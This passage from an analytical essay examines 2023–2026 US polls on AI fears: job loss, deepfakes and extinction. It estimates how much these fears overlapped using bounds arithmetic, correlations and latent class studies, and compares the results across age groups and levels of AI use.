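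The March and June polls prove much less. In March, it is possible that nobody who saw a real risk to civilisation expected unemployment to rise. Even if we count the 56% who were worried about AI's dangers more generally, the minimum overlap with those who expected unemployment to rise is only 8% of respondents. The June overlap could be as low as 9%, but that would require an odd combination of views, with everyone who expected AI to create jobs, or to make no difference to them, agreeing with the CAIS statement.

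The published totals prove more overlap between worry about deepfakes and jobs than between either and extinction, at least for mild worry. About 85% of the August respondents were at least somewhat concerned about deepfakes, and at least two-thirds were at least somewhat concerned about jobs, so about 52% or more must have been concerned about both. That is the closest the 2023 totals come to proving that a majority shared two of the three fears. At least 10% must have been very concerned about both.

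The published totals also limit how large the overlap could have been. In YouGov's July survey, only about 18% of adults worried about their own jobs, so people with both that worry and a fear of extinction could not have made up much more than 18% of the country. A campaign aimed at workers who felt personally threatened would have had to start with a group of about that size or appeal to people's fear for others.

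The same arithmetic applies to the overlap between fears and support for remedies. Monmouth found that 55% worried about AI's risk to human existence and 55% supported a federal AI agency, so anywhere from 10% to 55% could have held both views. In the May Reuters/Ipsos poll, 61% saw a possible risk to humankind's future and 62% thought companies that replace workers with AI should pay a penalty, so at least 23% must have held both views.

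### All three fears at once

YouGov's June poll is the only one of these to cover all three subjects in a single published questionnaire. In addition to the 54% on jobs and the 55% on the CAIS statement, 39% called the technology behind hyper-realistic images a bad thing for society. The three shares add up to 148%, and they would have to exceed 200% to guarantee any three-way overlap, so the totals don't prove that anyone held all three views.

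A sample of 100 people could match every published total without anyone holding all three views. Suppose 54 expect fewer jobs, and the 55 who agree with the CAIS statement are the other 46 plus nine of those 54. That leaves 45 who expect fewer jobs but don't agree with the statement, and all 39 critics of realistic images could be among them. The totals would also be the same if all 39 critics held the other two views.

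By the rule for two or more worries, at least 24% of the June sample must have held at least two of the three views. If the answers were completely unrelated, about 12% would have held all three. The results for separate groups don't prove that anyone held all three either. Donald Trump's 2020 voters were the gloomiest group in the published tables, with 67% expecting fewer jobs, 56% agreeing with the statement and 50% disliking realistic images. Those figures add up to 173%, and the total would have to exceed 200% to prove that some of them held all three views.

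The June question probably understates worry about deepfakes because it didn't mention deception. But even with the 85% that YouGov found in August, the three shares would have totalled 194%, too low to prove that anyone held all three views. In the July Harvard CAPS/Harris poll, the shares for misinformation (79%), destroyed jobs (63%) and the view that AI could be dangerous, as opposed to fears being overblown (74%), total 216%. The 16 points above 200% mean that at least 16% of respondents held all three views, though thinking AI could be dangerous is a much weaker view than fearing extinction.

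### Undecided answers and sampling error

In these bounds, an answer of "not sure" counts as not having the worry. This lowers the minimum overlap, sometimes by a lot. In June, 20% were not sure about jobs and 27% were not sure about the CAIS statement. If YouGov had pressed the undecided and they had split the same way as everyone else, about 68% would have expected fewer jobs, about 75% would have agreed with the statement, and the guaranteed overlap would have been 43% instead of 9%.

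Question format therefore explains much of the difference between the June and January minimums. Monmouth University's interviewers recorded "depends" or "don't know" only when people volunteered it, so almost everyone took a side. The Harvard CAPS/Harris poll's minimum of 42% is also high partly because its jobs question had no third answer. The lower figures from polls that offered "not sure" are better for estimating how many people had firm views on both subjects, while the others are better for seeing which way people lean.

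Undecided people also make the minimum overlap unlikely. The overlap in June could be exactly 9% only if *n*, the share holding neither view, was zero. Everyone unsure about jobs would then have agreed with the CAIS statement, and everyone unsure about the statement would have expected fewer jobs. If 10% of the sample were unsure about both, the overlap would be at least 19%. The published tables don't give the share who were unsure about both, but a person with no opinion on one unfamiliar question about AI probably has none on the next.

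Sampling error, by contrast, could lower these minimums, because each is the sum of two estimates and can include the errors in both. The January poll had a margin of 5.7 points. If both of its shares were too high by that much, the true minimum would be about 17% instead of 28%, and the maximum would fall from 55% to 49%. The June poll's margin of 2.6 points could lower its 9% minimum to about 4%, and the August poll's margin of roughly 4 points could lower its 10% to 2%. The 52% for mild concern about deepfakes and jobs could drop to 44%. These are worst cases, in which both shares are too high by the full margin. Rounding can move a minimum by another point.

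Demographic tables can sometimes narrow the range, since the bounds apply within each group as well as to the whole. Applying them to each age group in the June poll and combining the results narrows the range for jobs and the CAIS statement from 9–54% to roughly 10–50%. The range narrows more for fear and regulation in the January poll. Among adults under 35, 76% wanted a federal agency but only 46% worried about a threat to human existence. Among older people, worry was more common and just under half wanted the agency. Fewer than 49% of all adults can therefore have held both views, although 55% held each one.

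### What a correlation would add

The true overlap depends on how closely the two answers go together. The usual measure for a pair of yes-or-no answers is the correlation φ (phi). It is 0 when knowing one answer is no help in guessing the other, and positive when people with one worry are more likely than others to have the second. If the answers are unrelated, the share holding both is simply *pq*. Any correlation adds to that or subtracts from it:

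overlap = *pq* + φ√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)).

The square root is the product of the two answers' standard deviations, which are larger the more evenly people divide on each question. For the January pair, *pq* is 0.73 × 0.55, or about 40%, and the square root is about 0.22, so each 0.1 of correlation adds a little over two percentage points to the overlap.

| Pair | φ = 0 | φ = 0.2 | φ = 0.4 | φ at which half the sample holds both |
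|---|---|---|---|---|
| January: jobs and human existence | 40% | 45% | 49% | 0.45 |
| March: unemployment and breakdown in civilisation | 15% | 19% | 24% | Impossible |
| June: jobs and the CAIS statement | 30% | 35% | 40% | 0.82 |
| July: jobs and misinformation | 50% | 54% | 58% | About 0 |
| August: very concerned about deepfakes and about jobs | 30% | 35% | 40% | 0.82 |

The three values of φ are assumptions, chosen to show how much the estimates depend on them. Within each row, the estimates vary by eight to ten points across these values, far less than the bounds allow. The choice of question matters more. At a correlation of 0.2, the estimated overlap between a job fear and a catastrophe fear is 45% with the January wording and 19% with the March wording.

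Two views can have a correlation of 1 only if equal shares of people hold them, because otherwise some people must hold the more common view without the rarer one. The highest possible correlation for the January pair is about 0.67. For half of the June sample to have held both views, the correlation would have to be 0.82, which would mean that the two questions measured nearly the same opinion. So although a majority expected fewer jobs and a majority endorsed the CAIS statement, it is unlikely that a majority did both. There is no equally short formula for three fears, because the correlations between pairs do not determine how many people hold all three.

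### Published crosstabs of one fear by another

A crosstab of job worry by catastrophic-risk concern would make this inference unnecessary, but none of the pollsters in the table published one. Monmouth split its answers by demographic group. YouGov's June tables split answers by sex, age, race, party, 2020 vote, income and region, and Public First's by age, sex, ethnicity, region, education and party. Public First's respondents also rated themselves on traits such as being "anxious, easily upset", so a researcher with its microdata could separate people who feared AI in particular from people who were anxious in general. Another pollster may have published such a crosstab in 2023, but it never became part of the debate.

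Morning Consult's *National Tracking Poll #2304010* (2023) is closer in form. In early April the firm asked 2,203 adults how concerned they were about five possibilities, including AI acting outside human input and AI posing an existential threat, but none was about jobs or deepfakes. Its tables split every answer by demographics, use of AI, and awareness of artificial general intelligence (a machine able to do any task a human can) and the "singularity" (the point at which such a machine exceeds human intelligence).

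That awareness group allows a rare comparison between the bounds and a real overlap, although it concerns knowledge and not fear. Morning Consult found 1,307 people who had heard a lot or some about general intelligence, 907 who had heard as much about the singularity, and 1,362 who had heard as much about at least one. The first two totals alone allow an overlap of anywhere from about 1% to 41% of the sample. With the third, the overlap can be calculated as 1,307 + 907 − 1,362 = 852 people, or 39% of the sample. This is close to the maximum, as one would expect when the question defined one idea in terms of the other. The firm could have created the same kind of group for people concerned about an existential threat without doing any more interviews.

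The closest thing to a crosstab of fears came from YouGov's poll of 7–11 April, which asked about nine possible causes of human extinction, including AI. It found that 10% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about all nine, and 17% were not concerned about any. If the nine fears had been unrelated, those figures would have been less than 0.1% and about 0.3%.

The 17% is a minimum for the missing *n* from the start of this section. Extinction by nuclear weapons concerned 66% of Americans and extinction by AI concerned 46%, so from those totals alone the overlap could have been as low as 12%. But at least 17% were concerned about neither, so at least 29% must have been concerned about both, which is almost two-thirds of the people who feared extinction by AI. For climate change, at 52%, the same calculation raises the minimum overlap with AI from zero to 15%. The 17% also implies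 that 37% of Americans feared some other cause of extinction but not AI.

The 10% of people concerned about all nine causes and the 17% concerned about none also put a lower limit on the average correlation. The nine shares add up to 418%, so respondents were concerned about just over four causes on average. If the fears were unrelated, the variance in the number of causes per person, a measure of how much it differs between people, would be about 2.1. Because of those two groups, the variance must be at least about 5.4, whatever everyone else answered. A variance that large requires an average φ between pairs of fears of at least about 0.2.

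That supports the middle column of the table above more than the φ = 0 column, but only weakly. All nine questions were about the end of the human race and were answered on the same scale in the same sitting, so the answers should correlate more strongly than answers about employment and extinction would. Some of the people who were concerned about all nine, including alien invasion, may also have repeated one answer down the list without considering each question.

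## Did people who feared one harm fear the others?

Mostly they did, though the link is moderate. Since 2020 researchers have asked samples of Americans about several lists of AI dangers, and people who worry more than average about one danger usually worry more than average about the others. There is least evidence on the link between fears of job loss and catastrophe, the pair that matters most to a joint movement. Only one published analysis of 2023 answers covers both, and its questions were about how likely and how damaging each danger was, which is not quite the same as worry. Part of the link may come from people's temperament or how they fill in questionnaires.

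### Correlations, factors and classes

The φ that links two yes-or-no answers is a special case of the ordinary correlation coefficient, *r*, which also handles answers on a scale. Suppose four people rate their worry from 0 to 4, scoring 4, 3, 2 and 1 for jobs and 3, 2, 1 and 0 for extinction. The correlation is exactly 1, because each person's extinction score is one point below their jobs score. But if a score of 3 or more counts as worried, two of the four worry about jobs and only one worries about extinction. A high correlation means that the people most worried about one harm tend to be the most worried about the other, but very few people may be worried about both.

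Researchers use factor analysis to look for a hidden score that would explain a set of correlations. In an invented example, everyone has some level of general AI worry, which correlates 0.8 with their answer on jobs, 0.7 with their answer on fake videos and 0.6 with their answer on extinction. Statisticians call these three numbers loadings. If the answers have nothing else in common, the correlation between any two of them is the product of their loadings, which gives 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42. A researcher sees only those three correlations and calculates the loadings from them. The square of the jobs loading, for example, is 0.56 × 0.48 ÷ 0.42 = 0.64, so the loading is 0.8. The squared loadings (64%, 49% and 36%) are the share of the variation in each answer that the factor accounts for, so general AI worry explains about half of the variation on average. One factor can fit almost any three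 positive correlations, so testing whether a single factor explains the answers requires at least four questions.

Latent class analysis groups people rather than questions. The researcher assumes that the population contains a few hidden groups and that answers to different questions are unrelated within each group. Say half the population is alarmed, with a 90% chance of holding any given worry, and half is calm, with a 10% chance. Half of all people then hold each worry. Mixing the two groups is the only reason that 41% hold both worries in any given pair, rather than the 25% expected if worries were unrelated across the population.

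The two methods are often different ways of describing the same data. If classes differ only in how worried their members are about every harm, they are ranges on a single scale. A class that worried a lot about job loss but little about catastrophe, or the reverse, would be a much worse sign for a joint movement.

### What the 2023 answers show

*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey that comes closest to this question. It ran for three weeks in October, recruited 400 registered voters through an online platform, and kept 396 after dropping four who failed every attention check. Each voter saw 18 dangers from "advanced AI", one at a time and in random order, and used sliders to rate how likely each was within a decade or two and how much impact it would have on society. The item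 closest to job loss was economic disruption with significant job losses, and the closest to deepfakes was information warfare, which gave deepfakes as an example. Three items were close to catastrophe, namely an AI-run dystopia, the collapse of civilisation and human extinction.

The researchers who ran the survey treated risks as a cluster when people's ratings of them correlated above 0.5. Voters' ratings of the impact of an AI takeover of government, the collapse of civilisation and extinction formed a tight cluster, with correlations between 0.66 and 0.74. Voters who thought a global financial meltdown likely also tended to think catastrophe likely. The meltdown item formed a separate cluster with misuse, such as terrorist attacks. In voters' ratings of impact, economic harm clustered with cyberattacks and with a collapse in people's ability to tell what is true. Among the 118 machine-learning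 researchers who completed the same survey, ratings of likelihood showed few such links.

The questionnaire listed financial meltdown and job losses under separate items. Its example of a meltdown was a stock market crash caused by automated trading, while job losses came under "economic instability". Gruetzemacher and colleagues name the meltdown as the economic risk that voters tied to catastrophe. This doesn't show that voters also tied job losses to catastrophe, even if fear of job losses went along with fear of a meltdown, because two things can each correlate with a third without correlating with each other. If A correlates 0.5 with B, and B correlates 0.5 with C, the correlation between A and C can be anything from −0.5 to 1.

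The 0.5 cut-off could also hide real but weaker links. With 396 people, sampling error alone can move a correlation of 0.5 by about 0.07 in either direction. The sample was also better educated than the country: 55% held at least a bachelor's degree, compared with about a third of adults. The researchers weighted the average ratings to correct for this, but mention no weights when describing the correlations. They have put the anonymised answers online, so anyone could count the voters who rated job losses, information warfare and catastrophe all as likely. That would be the closest 2023 figure for how many people held all three fears.

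*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) reanalyzes answers that 1,099 American adults gave between May and July 2023 to a supplement to the Sentience Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, whose data are public. Respondents rated four statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The average was 3.86 for "AI is likely to cause human extinction", just below the neutral point of 4. It was 4.39 for possible harm to the respondent, 4.94 for harm to people in the US and 5.07 for harm to future generations.

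The four answers held together well. Their Cronbach's alpha was 0.88, on a measure that runs up to 1 and rises both with the average correlation between questions and with the number of questions. For *k* questions with an average correlation *r*, it is

α = *kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

An alpha of 0.88 from four questions implies an average correlation of about 0.65 between them. In mid-2023, people who thought extinction was likely also tended to expect AI to harm them, their country and their descendants. But the index has no questions about jobs or deepfakes. Someone who agreed that AI "may be harmful to me personally" could have been thinking of losing their job, identity theft or killer robots.

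Nobody appears to have published a similar analysis of the year's two main polls with random samples. The gap matters mainly for Monmouth University's January poll, because the same people answered its questions on jobs and on human existence. Pew Research Center's August survey measured none of the three fears.

### Later lists of worries

The longest list of worries dates from October 2025. In *Study Report*, the technical version of the Clearer Thinking study, Travis M. asked 403 people to rate 16 concerns on the same scale, from "not at all concerned" to "extremely concerned". The concerns, shown one at a time in random order, included job elimination, deepfakes and loss of control. The two items on control were handing more and more decisions to AI, and superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly everything. Neither definition mentioned extinction.

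All 120 pairs of concerns correlated positively, with an average of 0.48, and a factor analysis found that one factor accounted for about half of the variance. Travis M. presents these as two pieces of evidence that people have an overall level of concern about AI, but the size of the factor follows almost automatically from the average correlation. When 16 answers correlate 0.48 on average, a single score can capture about (1 + 15 × 0.48) ÷ 16, or 51%, of their variance. No second factor was nearly as strong, which is more informative. If the public had split as the safety and ethics camps did, with some people worried about present harms and others about future ones, a second strong factor should have appeared.

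If worry roughly follows a bell curve, a correlation of 0.48 means that about 66% of people above the median on one concern are also above it on another, compared with 50% if the concerns were unrelated. For yes-or-no answers, that is a correlation (φ) of about 0.3. At that level, about 47% of Americans in Monmouth's January 2023 poll would have both expected AI to hurt jobs and worried about its threat to human existence. In YouGov's June 2023 poll, about 37% would have both expected fewer jobs and agreed with the CAIS statement.

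Those estimates apply an average correlation from 2025 to a pair of concerns from 2023. That average includes similar pairs, such as "inequality" and "concentration of power". Jobs and extinction are less alike, so their correlation may have been lower. The published significance level (below 0.002 for every pair) rules out any correlation under about 0.15 among the 16 concerns, but a pair could still fall well below the average.

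An earlier survey, with a different panel and scale, produced nearly the same figure. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, asked 1,330 American adults in May 2024 to rate, from 1 to 7, their concern about eight possible outcomes of AI. These included a threat to the respondent's own job, realistic fake photos and audio meant to influence an election, and robots that become sentient or conscious. The eight answers had an alpha of 0.87, which implies an average correlation of about 0.46. The election fakes worried people most, and almost 40% were "extremely concerned" about them. The robot question is a poor measure of fear of catastrophe, since a person could find conscious robots disturbing without expecting a disaster, or could find them appealing.

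### Sorting people into classes

The best classification of the public from before ChatGPT uses data from 2020. Bao, Krause and colleagues (2022), in *Whose AI?*, applied latent class analysis to a nationally representative sample of 2,700 Americans, using their views of AI's risks and of its benefits, and found five segments:

- the negative (33%), who thought the risks outweighed the benefits
- the ambivalent (29%), who saw high risks and high benefits
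- the tepid (24%), who saw slightly more benefit than risk
- the ambiguous (8%), who saw moderate amounts of both
- the indifferent (7%), who saw little of either.

People with a strong sense of AI's dangers weren't necessarily hostile to it. The ambivalent segment, nearly three in ten people, had both strongly positive views of AI and a strong sense of its dangers. No segment was simply enthusiastic.

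Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, did the same for a survey that Pew ran from 12 to 18 August 2024, with 5,255 usable respondents from its random panel. Six of their nine indicators measured worry, on a five-point scale, about biased decisions, impersonation, misuse of personal information, inaccurate information, reduced human connection and job loss. The other three were whether people felt more excited or more concerned about AI, whether they trusted it with important decisions, and whether they thought regulation had gone too far or not far enough. None was about extinction or loss of control, so the study covers jobs and deepfakes but not catastrophe.

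Rafe and colleagues used Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1, to measure how closely two categorical answers go together. It was 0.35 for worries about job loss and impersonation. Worry about job loss was most closely tied to worries about reduced human connection and misuse of personal information (both 0.38). Across the six worries, the values ranged from 0.33 to 0.45.

The analysis produced four classes. On all six worries, people in "Extreme Alarm" (29%) usually answered "extremely concerned", "Concerned Pragmatists" (43%) mostly answered "very concerned", and "Moderate Skeptics" (18%) mostly answered "somewhat concerned". People in the last class, "AI Ambivalent" (11%), gave scattered answers that leaned towards little concern, and 44% of them were more excited than concerned about AI.

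Rafe and colleagues read these as distinct kinds of people, but for the six worries their own results suggest points on a single scale. People in each of the first three classes mostly gave the same answer to all six. The measure of fit also kept improving up to seven classes, as one would expect from cutting a continuous scale into bands. They stopped at four partly because the gains were shrinking and partly because the next solution contained a class of only 1.5%. This is fairly good news for a joint movement, because no class worried about job loss but not impersonation, or the reverse.

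Members of the alarmed class had a 94% chance of being extremely concerned about impersonation and a 74% chance of being extremely concerned about job loss, so at least 68% of them must have been extremely concerned about both. That comes to about a fifth of all American adults in August 2024. The totals from YouGov's August 2023 poll imply only that at least 10% were "very concerned" about both.

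### Job worry and pessimism in May 2026

A crosstab of job worry against a broader view of AI was not published until 2026. YouGov (2026) polled 1,549 adult citizens from 9 to 11 May and found that 74% of those who were very worried about AI replacing jobs were pessimistic about AI's long-term effects, compared with 48% of those who were somewhat or slightly worried and 35% of those who were not worried at all.

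The jobs question in The Economist/YouGov (2026) was about "jobs that you and your family depend upon", which is narrower than the national job market and a little wider than the respondent's own job. On that question, 25% were very worried, 26% somewhat, 25% slightly and 24% not at all. The other question was whether people were optimistic or pessimistic about "the long-term impact of AI on society", and 51% were pessimistic.

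About 18% of the sample was both very worried about family jobs and pessimistic about society, compared with 13% if the answers had been unrelated (φ is about 0.27). The link is loose, since roughly one pessimist in six had no worry about family jobs at all, and a quarter of the very worried were not pessimists. Pessimism about society is also different from concern about catastrophic risk. Someone who expects mass unemployment has reason to be pessimistic, so part of the link comes from asking about the same fear twice. The result dates from 2026, three years after the summer in question, and shows only that by then people who worried about jobs tended to take a darker view of AI.

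| Survey | Nearest item on jobs | Nearest item on fake media | Nearest item on catastrophe | How closely answers went together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIMS supplement, May–July 2023 | None | None | Human extinction | About 0.65 on average |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, October 2023 | Disrupted economy with significant job losses | Information warfare | Dystopia, collapse, extinction | Above 0.5 within clusters |
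| Palm and colleagues, May 2024 | Own job under threat | Faked election media | Robots becoming sentient | About 0.46 on average |
| Rafe and colleagues, August 2024 | Job loss | Impersonation | None | V of 0.33 to 0.45 among worries |
| Travis M., October 2025 | Elimination of jobs | Misinformation, including deepfakes | Ceding control; superintelligence | 0.48 on average |
| The Economist/YouGov, May 2026 | Jobs the family depends on | None | None (pessimism about society) | φ of about 0.27 |

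These measures are not strictly comparable, but the link appears strongest among four similarly worded statements about harm, weaker across varied lists, and weakest between two questions with different answer scales. In Pew's 2024 survey, the six worries, which shared a five-point scale, were also more closely tied to one another than to the three questions with other answer options (0.09 to 0.27). Some links may be weaker because people hold different views on different subjects, but a shared answer scale could also make worries look more connected than they are.

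### Real worry or a way of answering?

Three things could make people who rate one AI harm highly rate the others highly too. They might have a real, general worry about AI that affects their answers to every question about it. They might have an anxious temperament and rate any danger highly, whether or not it involves AI. Or their answers might reflect a response style, such as agreeing with whatever the pollster suggests, always choosing the strongest word, or ticking the same column all the way down the page. An organiser could work with general AI worry, but an anxious temperament would be less useful and a response style would be no use.

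YouGov's poll of April 2023 is the strongest evidence for the sceptics. In that poll, 10% of people were concerned about all nine listed causes of human extinction, and 17% were concerned about none. Those two groups alone would have produced an average correlation of about 0.28 between the nine fears, even if everyone else had answered each question independently.

But the other 73% were concerned about some causes and not others. Just over a fifth of the 46% who were concerned about extinction by AI were concerned about everything on the list. The rest of that group, 36% of the public, chose AI but left out at least one other threat, which takes some thought about the question.

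Concern about AI also varied with use of AI tools, while concern about nuclear weapons barely did. Among people who never used AI tools, 37% were concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 63% of those who used them somewhat or very often. The figures for nuclear weapons were 69% and 70%. If frequent users were just more anxious, or more inclined to tick "concerned", they should have been more concerned about nuclear weapons too. But they were more concerned than non-users about some of the other threats, so temperament or response style may still explain part of the gap.

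#### How much could lazy answering explain?

Suppose some respondents give the same answer to every question and the rest answer each question independently. If both groups' answers are spread over the scale in the same way, the correlation between any two questions equals the share of respondents who repeat their answer. Travis M.'s average correlation of 0.48 would then require 48% of the sample to have repeated their answer. That is hard to believe, because respondents saw the concerns one at a time and in random order.

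In the 2024 Pew data, at most 42% of respondents could have given the same answer to all six worries. Rafe and colleagues counted 3,197 different combinations of answers to their nine questions. At most 135 of these could have come from people who repeated one answer, because there were five answers to repeat and 27 ways of answering the other three questions. The remaining combinations required at least 3,062 people (58%) who varied their answers. The true share of repeaters was probably far below 42%, and some of them will have meant their answers.

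This doesn't deal with people who tend to agree or choose strong answers but don't give identical answers every time. One way to check for a tendency to agree is to word the same idea in opposite directions, which the 2023 AIMS supplement did once. On a 7-point scale, respondents' average agreement was 4.90 with a statement supporting regulation to slow AI development and 3.40 with a statement opposing it. Consistent answers would add up to 8. These add up to 8.30, so the average answer leaned towards agreement by only about 0.15 of a point. A minority of respondents could still have agreed habitually, which would have inflated the link between the four risk statements because they were all worded in the same direction.

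*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* reports Harman's test, a common check for such effects. All the main variables go into one factor analysis, and a single factor that explains more than half of the variance is a warning sign. Here a single factor explained 37%, which the paper treats as only suggestive. The test is even less useful for a list made up entirely of worries, because real general worry and a response style would both produce one large factor.

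#### Anxious people and other dangers

Pew's 2024 survey is a better check on temperament because it also covered road safety. The most alarmed class rated all six driving hazards, from speeding to drink-driving, as the most serious. Rafe and colleagues take this as support for the cultural theory of risk, in which a person's worldview shapes how they see dangers of every kind. Some apparent worry about AI is evidently a wider tendency to see danger.

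But the differences were small. On a scale where 1 means a major problem and 3 means no problem, the alarmed class gave phone use at the wheel an average of 1.19, and the least concerned class gave it 1.45. The Concerned Pragmatists, a whole step less worried about AI, gave it 1.20. The alarmed and the pragmatists also rated speeding almost the same, at 1.38 and 1.39. The most alarmed did not always give the most anti-AI answer. When asked whether AI or humans drive better, they favoured the human driver less than the Moderate Skeptics did.

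Changes over time are another reason to doubt that one general level of worry explains all these fears. Worry about human existence rose by 11 points in Monmouth University's polls between 2015 and 2023 and fell by nine in YouGov's between 2023 and 2025, while the same pollsters' figures for jobs hardly moved. A single factor can describe how people differ in one month even if it doesn't determine how opinion changes over the years, but these trends suggest that the public keeps the fears at least partly separate.

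Lists also remind people of dangers that they wouldn't have mentioned. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025) reports the fears that 330 Americans, representative in age, sex, ethnicity and politics, described in their own words. Reduced employment came up 144 times, irresponsible use by countries or businesses 66 times, misinformation 55 times and AI becoming uncontrollable 49 times. All the themes together drew 493 mentions, or about one and a half per person. If no one was counted twice for the same theme, no more than 15% can have raised jobs, misinformation and loss of control together. People may have stopped typing before they had described all their fears. Even so, many of those who rate 16 dangers as worrying probably had only one or two in mind before they saw the list.

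#### Evidence that would separate them

The cleanest test would hold a person's answer on an unrelated danger constant and see how much of the link between AI worries survives. If two worries correlate *r* with each other, and each correlates *c* with the unrelated danger, the correlation that remains is

(*r* − *c*²) ÷ (1 − *c*²).

Suppose the correlation between worry about job loss and worry about extinction is 0.48. If each correlates at 0.3 with worry about dangerous driving, controlling for driving worry lowers the correlation only to 0.43, so a general tendency to worry explains little of it. If each correlates at 0.6 with driving worry, the correlation falls to 0.19, and most of the people who seem to share both AI fears are people who worry about everything.

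Some of the data for this calculation already exist. Pew's 2024 respondents answered questions on job loss, impersonation and driving, so a researcher could run it for two of the three fears. Public First's microdata would allow something similar for 2023, with respondents' ratings of their own anxiety in place of the driving questions. A new survey could do better by reversing the wording of half its questions, asking people to rank dangers as well as rate them, or raising one fear in a random half of the sample and checking whether the others change.

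Correcting for temperament can remove too much, though. A person may fear both nuclear war and AI because they don't trust governments to control dangerous technology. Holding the nuclear answer constant would treat that distrust as nervousness and remove it from the link between AI fears, even though it is a belief that a campaign on AI could use.

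## Which groups held each fear?

In 2023, age divided Americans over AI more than party, sex or education did, but which age group was more concerned depended on the question. Young adults were the most likely to worry about human extinction and about losing their own jobs, while people over 45 were the most likely to expect fewer jobs in the country and to dislike realistic AI images.

### The conflict over age

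In April, YouGov found that 60% of adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. In Quinnipiac's May poll, by contrast, people aged 50 to 64 were the most likely to call AI a danger to humanity. The poll's analyst, quoted in The Hill's *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity*, said the youngest Americans were the exception to the general pessimism. A Fox News poll the same month found that voters over 65 were among the most concerned and voters under 35 among the least (Fox News, 2023).

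| Poll, 2023 | View | Youngest group | Oldest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 60% | 30% |
| YouGov, July | Concerned about losing own job, hours or pay (workers) | 45% | 27% (aged 45–64) |
| Public First, March | AI takeover or destruction of civilisation is a top risk | 39% | 22% |
| Morning Consult, April | Concerned that AI poses an existential threat | 63% | 64% |
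| Public First, March | Misinformation is a top risk | 32% | 40% |
| YouGov, June | Agree with the CAIS statement | 49% | 58% |
| YouGov, June | AI's overall effect on society is negative | 27% | 40% |
| YouGov, June | Fewer US jobs | 45% | 59% |
| YouGov, June | Hyper-realistic images are bad for society | 25% | 44% |
| Pew Research Center, August | More concerned than excited | 42% | 61% |

The oldest group is 65 and over except in the July row, where YouGov interviewed too few older workers to report their results. The youngest group is 18–24 for Public First, 18–34 for Morning Consult and 18–29 for the rest.

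Wording explains much of the conflict. Morning Consult ran its poll from 3 to 6 April, within about a week of YouGov's two extinction polls, and all three were online. It asked how concerned people were that AI would "pose an existential threat to humans", and the answers hardly varied with age. Young adults gave almost the same answer to both firms, 63% and 60%, but the figure for over-65s was 30% in YouGov's polling and 64% in Morning Consult's. People often use "existential threat" loosely for any very serious danger, while "the end of the human race on Earth" can only mean extinction. An older person who found AI menacing but thought human extinction far-fetched could reasonably have said yes to Morning Consult and no to YouGov.

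The lead-in could also explain Morning Consult's result, because respondents had just read about the call for a pause and rated their concern about machines becoming sentient. But YouGov's poll of 3 April also quoted the pause letter immediately before its extinction question, and it still found a strong age effect.

The Public First poll fits the same reading, because its wording was also literal. Among people aged 25 to 34, 38% put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a century at one in ten or higher, compared with 17% of over-65s. Some of that gap comes from older people declining to guess, but leaving out the "don't knows" only narrows it to 45% against 25%.

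Older people were more likely to agree with the CAIS statement, which mentions extinction. Among over-65s, 31% agreed strongly, compared with 17% of under-30s. This isn't necessarily a counterexample, because people could agree with the statement without being afraid.

Young adults were also more worried about human extinction in general. In April, before YouGov mentioned any cause, 62% of under-30s and 29% of over-65s were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race. That gap is slightly larger than the gap for AI, so the age gap for AI may reflect attitudes to extinction as much as attitudes to AI. The gaps for climate change, asteroids and alien invasion were about as wide as the gap for AI, but concern about nuclear weapons and world war did not vary with age.

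The answers about aliens raise the possibility that some young respondents in these online polls clicked through without much thought, which would inflate their agreement with unlikely ideas. Public First found a little direct evidence of this when it asked people who had put the extinction risk below 1% for their reasons. Among the 18–24s, 10% said they had chosen the answer by mistake, compared with 1% of the over-65s. That group had only 91 people, but careless answering would produce this kind of difference.

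Carelessness probably doesn't explain the whole gap. When Public First asked which dangers posed a real risk of civilisation breaking down, young and old chose asteroids about equally often (31% and 30%), but 37% of those aged 25 to 34 chose AI, against 19% of the over-65s. The safest conclusion is that older Americans were more hostile to AI in society, while younger ones were more willing to believe it could end the world.

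### People who used or followed AI

There was a similar reversal by familiarity with AI. On Pew's question about daily life, 47% of people who had heard a lot about AI were more concerned than excited, compared with 58% of those who had heard a little. But in YouGov's April poll, frequent users of AI tools were 26 points more concerned about extinction than people who never used them.

Age explains part of that gap. In YouGov's June poll, about a third of under-30s used AI tools at least weekly, compared with 6% of over-65s. Suppose concern about extinction fell in even steps from 60% in the youngest of YouGov's four age groups to 30% in the oldest, and AI use made no difference within any group. Because frequent users are younger on average, they would still be nine or ten percentage points more likely to be concerned than people who never used AI. Age would then explain less than half of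 the gap.

In Morning Consult's poll, 70% of weekly AI users were concerned about an existential threat, compared with 60% of people who had not used AI in the past month. The gap seems to come mostly from non-users having no opinion, since 17% of them chose "don't know", compared with 5% of weekly users. Among people who gave an opinion, 74% of weekly users and 72% of non-users were concerned. Age cannot explain the gap, because concern in that poll was about the same across age groups.

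Having heard of superhuman AI mattered somewhat more. About 71% of people who had heard of artificial general intelligence or the singularity were concerned, against 50% of everyone else, though the gap narrowed to about nine points when "don't know" answers were excluded. In a YouGov poll from the end of 2024, 49% of those who claimed to know a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36% of all adults, according to MarketingProfs. Safety campaigners were most likely to meet people who used AI and followed the subject, and those people's views were a misleading guide to the rest of the public's.

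### The country's jobs and one's own

The age gap in worry about jobs also reversed, depending on whether the question was about the country or the worker's own job. In June, 65% of people aged 45 to 64 expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country, compared with 45% of under-30s. In July, when YouGov asked workers about their own job, hours or pay, 45% of under-30s and 41% of those aged 30 to 44 were worried, compared with 27% of those aged 45 to 64. Yet 47% of workers aged 45 to 64 expected AI to cut jobs in their industry, more than in either younger group. Many of them may have expected to retire before those cuts happened.

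The pattern by race was similar. Black Americans were less likely than white Americans to expect fewer jobs nationally (46% against 56% in June), but Black workers were much more likely than white workers to fear for their own jobs.

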